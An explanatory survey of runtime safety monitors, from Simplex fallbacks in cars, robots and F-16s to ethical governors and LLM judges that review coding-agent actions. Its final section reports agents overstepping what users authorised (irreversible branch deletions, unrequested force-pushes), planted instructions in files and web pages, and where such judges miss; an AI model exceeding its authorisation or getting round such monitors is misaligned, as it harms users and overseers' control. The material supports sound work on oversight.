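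For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe set follows from the stopping distance. Let *v* be the car's speed, *a* the deceleration when the fallback brakes, and *t* the delay before the brakes take effect. The car travels *vt* during the delay and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. At 20 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, it needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop.

The monitor can't wait until exactly 50 metres remain, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and finds the obstacle 51 metres away, the car will be 49 metres away at the next check, which is too late. It has to allow for the distance the car covers between checks, *vT*, where *T* is the interval. The switching condition, if the car doesn't speed up between checks, is therefore

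distance to obstacle < *v*(*t* + *T*) + *v*²/2*a*

| Time between checks | Distance at which the fallback takes over |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 52 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 60 metres |
| 1 second | 70 metres |

A slower monitor has to intervene earlier, so it also overrules the main system in situations the main system would have handled. Suppose the planner has noticed a queue of traffic and brakes gently, at 3.5 m/s². To be sure of not triggering the monitor, the planner has to aim to stop about 2 metres short of the last car if the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and 13 metres short if it checks every second. If the planner aims to stop any closer, the fallback may brake hard unnecessarily.

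### A delivery robot with a cautious fallback

Most machines have no formula as convenient as the stopping distance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to find the safe set of a delivery robot. The robot drives on a pavement two metres wide and must stay within one metre of the planned path. The main system is a neural network that can drive at up to 1 m/s. The fallback steers towards a point on the path one metre ahead and never exceeds 0.5 m/s.

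Jäger and colleagues simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states, with different robot positions and angles to the path, on 100 random paths each. They kept the region of states from which the fallback reliably returned the robot to the path. In that region, the robot was never more than 0.681 metres from the path. They then subtracted 0.05 metres, the most the robot can travel between checks, just as the car's monitor has to add 2 metres.

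Each controller ran 30 times on a simulated 70-metre track with square corners. One version of the network was fully trained, and another had its training stopped early so that it would drive badly.

| Controller | Worst distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly trained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Badly trained network with fallback | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
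| Fully trained network with fallback | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |

Simplex kept the robot within the one-metre limit with either network, though neither network did so alone. On this track, the robot was no faster with Simplex and the fully trained network than with the fallback alone, and it strayed further. On a gently curving track, the combination was about 9% faster than the fallback.

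A standard path-following controller, with no learning and no monitor, averaged 0.95 m/s on the square track and stayed within 0.73 metres of the path. Jäger and colleagues mainly wanted a safe way to test new planners, and the results support that use much better than they support using learned driving.

### Checking the fallback's plan on the road

Traditional Simplex needs a fallback proved safe in advance, and that proof is hard for systems with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each of the fallback's plans as the machine runs.

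The main system proposes one command. The fallback then writes a complete plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe, for example "accelerate for one step, then steer to the roadside and stop". The monitor simulates the plan. If every state in the plan is acceptable, and the system would stay in acceptable states if the last command were repeated forever, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the last plan it approved.

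The machine therefore always has a safe plan. The proof is a short induction, since the first plan is safe and the monitor only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan. The fallback can be wrong, or can itself be a neural network, because the trusted parts are now the monitor, the model it uses for simulation and the starting plan.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, similar to Ligatti and colleagues' transparency. They show that the main system keeps control throughout if it never gives a command from which recovery is impossible, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor always accepts that plan.

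The larger demonstration of Black-Box Simplex simulated 15 F-16 fighters crossing a circle to the opposite side, controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew unsupervised. With Black-Box Simplex, all the aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

The drawback is computing time. The monitor has to finish a simulation at every step, and if conditions such as wind are uncertain, it has to work out every state the aircraft might reach. A monitor that often runs out of time is still safe, but it keeps falling back on old plans.

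### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to a fallback changes more than necessary when the main system's command is nearly right. A *safety filter* changes the command as little as possible. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the main system requests *u*des and the filter sends *u*act, the command closest to *u*des that keeps the vehicle in the safe set. If the planner asks to accelerate at 3 m/s² and the most the car can safely do is 1 m/s², the filter sends 1 m/s². It passes safe requests through unchanged. Nav2's Collision Monitor includes a simple filter of this kind, a setting that slows a robot just enough to keep the time to a collision above a minimum.

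Filters interrupt the main system less than switching monitors do, but they are harder to design. A switching monitor only has to check whether one fixed response, such as braking hard, would still work, while a filter has to work out which of all the possible commands are safe and recalculate this at every step. A main system that keeps heading towards danger will also stay at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model matters most.

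Nesti and colleagues' second machine, a small rover, combined a crude filter with a switch. As the rover approached an obstacle, the trusted partition capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the partition commanded a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. When they doubled the network's speed commands in another run, the rover swerved from side to side and the caps took effect several times, but it finished the roughly 20-metre course without stopping.

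These were demonstrations, so they don't measure how often the zones would fail. Nesti and colleagues also made the side zones smaller than the front ones, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger side zones would have stopped the rover constantly.

### Letting the safe and learned parts share information

A fallback's caution often comes from a lack of information. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design for self-driving cars, has a trusted part that detects obstacles from laser measurements with a method simple enough to analyse. This part is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which depends on the obstacle's distance. If the learned part has missed one, the trusted part stops the car. But the trusted part has no information about lanes, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked harmlessly in the next lane.

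*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) proposed letting information flow both ways between the trusted and learned parts. When the trusted part rejects a command, it sends the learned part the constraint that the command broke, such as the position of the missed obstacle. The learned part can try again, and the fallback takes over only if the second attempt also fails. This feedback does not reduce safety, because the trusted part checks the new command like any other.

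More controversially, the learned part sends the trusted part its estimate of where the lane boundaries are. Based on this estimate, the trusted part brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only eases off the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and situation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

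| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned part alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The learned driver in these runs could not accept constraints, so the researchers tested the second attempt separately, using a different planner and simulator. That planner found a way past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both directions together.

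The gain in completed routes is large, but the trusted part now depends on learned outputs that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues limit the risk by restricting which learned outputs it may use. It may not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both detectors. It may use lane estimates, because lane estimation and obstacle detection don't use each other's outputs. They prove that, under this restriction, a fault in the learned obstacle detector alone still can't cause unsafe behaviour.

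The proof doesn't cover the case where the lane estimate and the obstacle detector are both wrong. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a wrong lane estimate leads to unsafe driving directly, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so when nothing catches it, and *f*₃ the chance that a wrong lane estimate misleads the trusted part. When both faults occur, the chance of unsafe driving is

- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex,
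- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) with Synergistic Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) with no trusted part at all.

If *f*₁ is 0.1, *f*₂ is 0.8 and *f*₃ is 0.5, these come to 10%, 46% and 82%. Whether the extra risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues say, depends on *f*₃ and on how often the two faults coincide. If a wrong lane estimate always makes the trusted part ignore the obstacle, *f*₃ is 1 and the trusted part gives no protection in this case.

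The two faults could well coincide, because in the experiment a single neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data. Neither output feeds into the other, which satisfies the rule, but heavy rain could make both wrong at once. This is the covariance that Littlewood and Rushby warned about, and a rule about information flow doesn't remove it. A builder who wants to use this design should measure how often the lane estimates are wrong when the network misses an obstacle.

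### The system that pulls fighter aircraft up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the same principle to a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

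The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches that profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the ground.

The developers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. This order suits a fighter because a violent pull-up at the wrong moment could cause an accident. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and if the system kept interrupting them, they would have good reason to switch it off. Acting at the last moment avoids most needless interventions, but it leaves little room for error in the prediction.

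Before the system entered service, the developers tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups were typical of those in service, this is good evidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 would fail.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The page is undated, but its count is higher than the 10 aircraft and 11 pilots the laboratory reported in July 2021. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. These figures don't show how often the system pulled up needlessly.

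More militaries are adopting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Taiwan expects to have it on all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two types of jet.

Auto GCAS operates under unusually favourable conditions. The ground doesn't move, engineers know very well how an F-16 flies, and one manoeuvre works almost everywhere. A car in city traffic has few of these advantages.

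### When there is nowhere safe to go

A fallback needs to bring the machine to a state it can stay in. A delivery robot can stop and a drone can land, but an aeroplane can do neither at short notice. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in circles that don't intersect, which would give people time to intervene before the fuel runs out. After Auto GCAS steers an aircraft clear of the ground, someone still has to fly it.

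Even for a car, stopping is safe only in some places. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway to avoid one collision risks another. The 52-metre calculation also assumed that the obstacle stays still, as does Bansal and colleagues' guarantee. If the obstacle is another car approaching at 20 m/s, it covers 90 metres in the 4.5 seconds the first car takes to stop. The gap also shrinks by 4 metres between checks instead of 2, so the monitor would have to act at 144 metres, and the oncoming car could still hit the stationary one. For such cases the designer needs a fallback that can steer as well as brake, which is harder to verify.

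### When the model of the physics is wrong

If the numbers in the switching condition are wrong, the car can crash even when the monitor and the fallback both work as designed. Suppose the road is icy and the car slows at 2 m/s², but the condition is based on 5 m/s². If the obstacle is just over 52 metres away at one check, the car covers 2 metres before the next check and another 10 before the brakes take effect. It then has 40 metres left to brake, and hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

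Jäger and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Their simulations predicted that the robot would never stray more than 0.681 metres once the fallback could take over, but it strayed 0.936 metres on the square track. The track's corners were sharper than any on the random paths they had used to find the safe set. The robot stayed within the one-metre limit only because the designers had some margin left.

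Hobbs and colleagues discuss models that allow for a range of possible behaviour, so that the guarantee holds across the whole range. Systems that use such models have to be more cautious in all conditions. A car that always allowed for ice would have to hand over control at 112 metres, even on a dry road.

Nesti and colleagues checked their balancing machine by varying the numbers in its model by 5% and looking for states that the monitor would wrongly accept. They found none, though they note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. They also had the monitor test the current state instead of the predicted next one, which saved computing time. They relied on the real safe set being larger than their estimate of it, and no failure occurred in their experiments.

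### Switching back and forth

Handing control back is also risky. Suppose the car's fallback brakes for an obstacle that the planner has missed, and the monitor returns control as soon as the car is slow enough to stop in time. The planner still hasn't detected the obstacle, so it accelerates, and the fallback has to brake again. Rapid switching is unpleasant for passengers, and it can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

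One remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues' balancing machine computes an instability index that is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when the index has fallen below 0.1.

Jäger and colleagues used a minimum time instead. Once their fallback takes over, it drives for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it needed in simulation to settle back onto the path. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sections of the square track were only 7.5 or 10 metres long. After each intervention at a corner, the robot was most of the way to the next corner before the network could drive again. This helps explain why the robot went no faster than it did with the fallback alone. Jäger and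 colleagues suggest allowing some quicker returns to the network as long as the average time between switches stays long enough, but the monitor would then have to check each return more closely.

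## Robots that judge the predicted consequences of their actions

A Simplex monitor predicts where the machine will be and whether it can still stay safe. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how to build moral rules into machines, have built monitors that also predict how an action would affect people. Such a monitor can reject even standing still if someone would be harmed as a result.

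### A governor for armed drones

In 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an *ethical governor*, a monitor that sits between an armed drone's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through four steps.

1. It turns sensor data and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". The perception system also has to supply its certainty that the target is a combatant, which must exceed a threshold set for the mission.
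2. It compares these statements with prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single match is enough to refuse the attack.
3. It checks whether any obligation applies, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. An attack that no rule forbids still doesn't go ahead unless some rule requires it.
4. It estimates proportionality. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release position that breaks no prohibition and does the least damage to people and buildings. A table gives the acceptable damage for each level of military necessity, from none at level 1 to high at level 5. If the damage is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and it refuses the attack if none is left.

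After a refusal, the drone continues its mission. The governor sends the planner the rule the attack would have broken, so the planner or a human commander can look for an alternative.

Arkin's group demonstrated this in simulation, with a controller that proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside the area where the mission allowed attacks. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the target's necessity level, 2 out of 5, permitted low collateral damage.

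These scenarios show that the program follows its rules, but not that it would work over a battlefield. The weapon data and the table were hypothetical, and Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the researchers supplied the facts about each scene in advance. Winfield, Michael and colleagues write in *Machine Ethics* that nobody had tested the governor on a real robot.

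Arkin later helped build a gentler version that did run on a robot. It monitored conversations between patients and healthcare advisers and intervened if, for example, the patient shouted or the adviser suggested a medicine that had caused a reaction before.

### Simulating each action before choosing

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a monitor that simulates each action the robot could take and compares the results. In their example, a person is about to walk into a hole near the robot. The monitor scores the danger to the robot and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

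| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the monitor picks one that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous to the person, in this case bumping into them before they reach the hole.

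Winfield and colleagues tested such a monitor with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole. A second robot, which could not detect the hole, stood in for a person. Every half second, the first robot's monitor simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. When the first robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When the second robot was heading for the hole, the first robot intercepted it every time.

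Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, developed the idea into a separate "Ethical Layer" and tested it on humanoid robots. About once a second, the layer

1. infers from the person's gaze which of two places they are walking to,
2. lists possible destinations for the robot, namely the two places and three points on the person's predicted path,
3. predicts where both would end up, assuming that they walk in straight lines and stop if they come within half a metre of each other,
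4. scores each outcome, and
5. sends the robot to the best destination if the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2.

The score for the person or the robot is

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

where *d* is the final distance in metres from the dangerous place. It is about 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the person is safe and has given no order, the layer adds the two scores together. Otherwise it counts only the person's. This reproduces the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which put human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own safety.

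Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments of five trials each, again with another robot playing the person. The robot avoided a dangerous place when left to itself, but walked to it when ordered. It intercepted a person heading for danger, even when this meant putting off an order. The person walked at less than half the robot's speed, which made interception fairly easy.

### Two people to rescue

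Both versions did worse with two people in danger. When Winfield and colleagues sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. It rescued neither in the other 14 or so. The stand-ins started equally far from the hole, so the monitor had no basis for favouring either, and the robot tried to reach both until it was too late. The successes were partly luck, because small differences in timing made the monitor detect one danger first.

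Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to rank people, but the robot didn't need a ranking. It would probably have saved more people by sticking with whichever person it had turned towards first. A Simplex system avoids switching back and forth in a similar way, by setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it.

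Vanderelst and Winfield's layer failed in a different way. For each destination, it added up both people's scores, and it chose the destination with the highest total. When the two people walked at different speeds towards different dangers, the robot went to the slower one, who had more time left. In ten more runs with both set to the same speed, it went to whichever happened to be slower. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this. A sensible rescuer might stop the faster person and then go back for the slower one, but the layer compared only single actions, not sequences of them. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier governors and proposes judging whole courses of behaviour and keeping a running total of deviations.

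Adding up people's scores would also be hard to defend in a self-driving car in Germany. Winfield, Michael and colleagues quote a German government rule that prohibits offsetting victims against one another in unavoidable accidents.

### Turning the layer against the person

A layer that can predict what helps a person can also predict what harms them. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) with a game in which a person has to choose between two buttons on the floor. Only the robot has information about which is correct. It can do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one, and the layer assumes that the person will go wherever the robot points.

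Changing one line of code produced three different robots.

| Score the layer maximises | Person heads for the correct button | Person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The person's | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button |
| The robot's own | Robot goes to the correct button and blocks the person | Robot goes to the correct button |
| The person's, with a minus sign | Robot points to the wrong button | Robot does nothing |

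Each combination ran three times with the same result.

In a 2016 preprint of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, though they argued that engineering could not prevent their misuse and that preventing it would require governance backed by legislation. By 2018 they had concluded that, even with strong governance, the risk of somebody corrupting a robot's ethical rules raises "serious doubts over the wisdom of embedding ethical decision making" in safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They worried about dishonest manufacturers, users or technicians who choose bad settings, and most of all hackers, who might turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons.

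Isolating the rules in memory that the main system cannot write to would prevent a fault or an intruder in that system from adding the minus sign. Arkin's design also required two keys to change the laws of war in its memory. Vanderelst and Winfield considered encrypting the rules or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server, but a determined attacker could steal the keys. A manufacturer with the right to update the robot could still change the rules, whatever barriers the robot contains.

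Isolating the rules also does not protect the facts they apply to. If somebody misinformed the helpful robot about which button was correct, it would steer the person to the wrong one even though its rules were intact.

Another protection is to limit what the monitor can do. The reversed robot did harm by pointing. A monitor that could only veto actions could not have made it point, but it could not have made the robot rescue anybody either. A builder who wants rescues needs a monitor that can start actions, and such a monitor can do more harm if somebody corrupts it.

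How much danger the ethical layer adds depends on the rest of the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot without explicit ethics is much harder to turn into a weapon. This is convincing for a simple machine with no other model of human behaviour. But a driverless car's planner already has to predict where people will walk, so leaving out the ethical layer would hinder an attacker much less.

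### What each design has to trust

| | Ethical governor | Ethical layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Laws and orders as logical conditions, and a table of acceptable damage | Scores for distance from danger, and an order of priority |
| Prediction | Damage and casualties from each weapon and release position | Where the robot and the people will end up |
| Perception | Who is a combatant and what is nearby | Where people are, where they are heading and which places are dangerous |

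The experiments hardly tested perception. Overhead cameras tracked the robots in Bristol, and the researchers specified which places were dangerous. Dennis and Fisher call gathering evidence a particularly under-explored part of the field. This work can be harder than locating a person, because a fall that would bruise one person could kill a frail one.

The rules are the easiest part to check. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the layer's combined score with a fixed order of comparisons. The layer first compares how far each plan keeps the person from danger, then how well it carries out the person's command, then how safe it keeps the robot. A model checker tried every possible combination of comparison results and confirmed that the layer always chose according to the fixed order.

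With two plans, each check took under a minute. With three, Bremner and colleagues stopped the unfinished checks after a week. They then assumed that if plan 1 beats plan 2 and plan 2 beats plan 3, plan 1 also beats plan 3, and the checks finished in 64 to 76 hours. The robot in their rescue experiments compared five plans, but they considered the three-plan check sufficient because the layer generates three plans of its own when someone is in danger.

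The proof takes the simulation's results as given. It shows, for instance, that the layer never picks a plan that the simulation rates as significantly dangerous for the person if another plan is rated safer. If the simulation is wrong, the proof still holds, but the person may still get hurt. Bremner and colleagues say they can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

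The robot's simulation misjudged walking times, so the robot reached the person from the side instead of meeting them head-on. An extra rule favouring plans that gave the robot more time to wait at the meeting point corrected this, but it also moved the meeting point much closer to the danger. An earlier attempt to verify the 2014 system on a simplified grid had given very different probabilities from the experiments.

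Dennis and Fisher propose a system in which several specialised parts gather evidence, for example one on safety and another on privacy, and a separate "ethical arbiter" applies explicit rules to their findings. Engineers could then verify the arbiter by proof and test each source of evidence separately.

### Whether such checks amount to judgement

A common objection is that legal and moral judgement can't be reduced to checks like these. In the convoy scenario, somebody set the necessity level and the table's limits beforehand, and the governor then compared a damage estimate with one of those limits. It could not assess whether destroying this convoy was worth the lives of the people in that taxi, which is what proportionality is about.

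Arkin and colleagues replied partly by comparing the governor with people, arguing that it would evaluate more options before an attack than a typical soldier does. Their design also left some judgements to people, who authorise the use of lethal force, write the mission's rules and can override them. They acknowledged that telling combatants from civilians accurately was a major assumption, but believed it would eventually be possible. Their reply answers the charge that a machine would be careless better than the charge that it can't weigh one thing against another, because searching more release positions doesn't help if the table is wrong.

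Critics of the Bristol robots say they are not ethical, just safe in a wider range of situations. Winfield, Michael and colleagues answer that someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole has done something moral, and that a robot built to do the same carries out its designers' good intentions. They also quote a moral philosopher who granted that such a robot attends to consequences, which are "one kind of moral consideration". Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* gives a practical reason for starting with consequences: a robot can estimate them by simulation, while it is much harder to work out how to build one that acts from duty or virtue.

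Which harms the robot can predict matters more to a builder than whether to call it ethical. Dennis and Fisher note that simulation can predict collisions but not threats to a person's free will. Their example is a home-support robot whose owner smokes. They suggest the robot should check that the owner understands the risks and then leave the owner alone, whereas a layer that scored only distance from danger would keep interfering.

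### Learned simulators and learned judges

All these monitors used simulators and rules that people had written. Robots increasingly use a *world model*, a neural network that has learned to predict what will happen after an action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes robots whose main system proposes several sequences of actions. The world model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the most promising one. In a test in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), the robot chose among eight candidates at each step. *τ0-VLA* (2026) adds a learned judge that discards the weaker candidates, using a predicted image of how each subtask would end.

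These systems use the same procedure as the ethical layer, but they score progress on a task rather than harm to people. To use one as a monitor, a builder would need a different score and would need to measure how well the world model predicts accidents, which are probably rare in the recordings it learned from.

Language models can also act as the judge. In *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a language model labeled possible robot actions in science-fiction stories as desirable or undesirable, then wrote rules to block the undesirable ones. People could read such rules before a robot used them. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) examine a milder version of the two-person rescue, in which a language model decides how a social robot should divide its attention among several people.

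Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, put a small language model in charge of vetoing a simulated robot arm's tasks. They trained it on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It reads a description of the task, without any information from sensors, and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score,

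*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

where *U* is 1 minus the probability of the likelier verdict, and *V* is the variance of the two probabilities. If *R* reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The model classified 73% of 2,782 descriptions correctly. Labelling every description acceptable would have been 54% accurate. The model missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable cases (33%) and wrongly flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. As training went on, its training error kept falling while its error on new examples roughly tripled, a sign that it was memorising the training examples.

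The risk scores formed two clusters, one around 0.1 and the other just under 0.7. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut take this as evidence that the governor can separate routine tasks from dangerous ones. But the formula gives a score near 0.1 to any confident verdict of "acceptable" and near 0.7 to any confident verdict of "unsafe", whether or not the verdict is correct. The clusters therefore show only that the model was confident, and a model that has memorised its training examples is often confident even when it is wrong.

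## Language models as judges of software agents' actions

The small model that could veto a simulated robot arm's tasks missed a third of the unacceptable ones. Companies that sell coding agents now use much more capable models for a similar job, and two of these companies have published error rates.

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve most actions that could change something. Approval prompts protect users only if they read them, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the prompts. In auto mode, which the company described in March 2026, a second language model reviews actions in the user's place. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions.

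### From request to verdict

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project, and it can exist on the user's own machine, on a shared server, or on both. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, the agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern that matched the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Under the March design, auto mode would handle the command like this:

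1. Fixed rules come first. Auto mode always allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also respects narrow permissions that the user has set up, for example to run a code formatter, but it suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the judge.
2. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project, because version control lets the user review them later.
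3. The delete command fits neither category, so it goes to the judge. In a quick first stage, the judge answers only yes or no to blocking, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass at this point and run.
4. If the first stage flags the command, the judge reads the same material again and reasons step by step. It compares the command with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user authorised. This deletion is irreversible, the request was vague, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the judge should block it.
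5. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, not a way around the block. It could delete only the local branches, for instance.
6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode hands the decision back to the user.

If the user does want the branches on the server deleted, general approval may not be enough. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite the shared history of a branch) doesn't count until the user also names the branch. The approval normally covers one action, so the judge will block the next one.

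Auto mode also refuses an action if the judge returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. A coding agent can usually wait without harm, like the robot whose motors run only with the monitor's permission signal.

### What the judge gets to read

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, because the agent could write a persuasive justification, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, because outsiders can plant instructions in files and web pages. If a web page tells the agent to upload a password file, the judge never reads the page, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask for the upload.

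Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the judge worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's wishes, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent more room to frame its actions. A judge given only the tool calls missed the fewest such actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no figures for this comparison, and the test set had only 52 cases, so the differences could be small.

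The drawback is that the judge can't tell where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the judge can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In the branch example, it can't check who owns the branches that match the pattern. By Ferrando's condition, no judge with this view can be right in both cases.

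Anthropic has since given the judge some of the missing facts from sources that the agent doesn't write. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks for such work and gives the judge the result. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public. After Anthropic added this kind of context, the judge's miss rate on attacks built by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

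### The March error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False alarms (real calls) | Missed (overeager actions) | Missed (synthetic leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
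| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a judge to catch too.

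In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The stricter conditions for approval in the current documentation address this weakness, but the company has not published a new figure for the same 52 cases.

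### Why most blocks are false alarms

As with Tether, most alarms will be false if violations are rare enough, even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones, of which the judge blocks 83. It also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 83 of roughly 4,083 blocks, or 2%, are justified.

The 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

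| Share of actions that are dangerous | Correct blocks per million actions | Missed | False alarms | Blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 4,000 | 17% |
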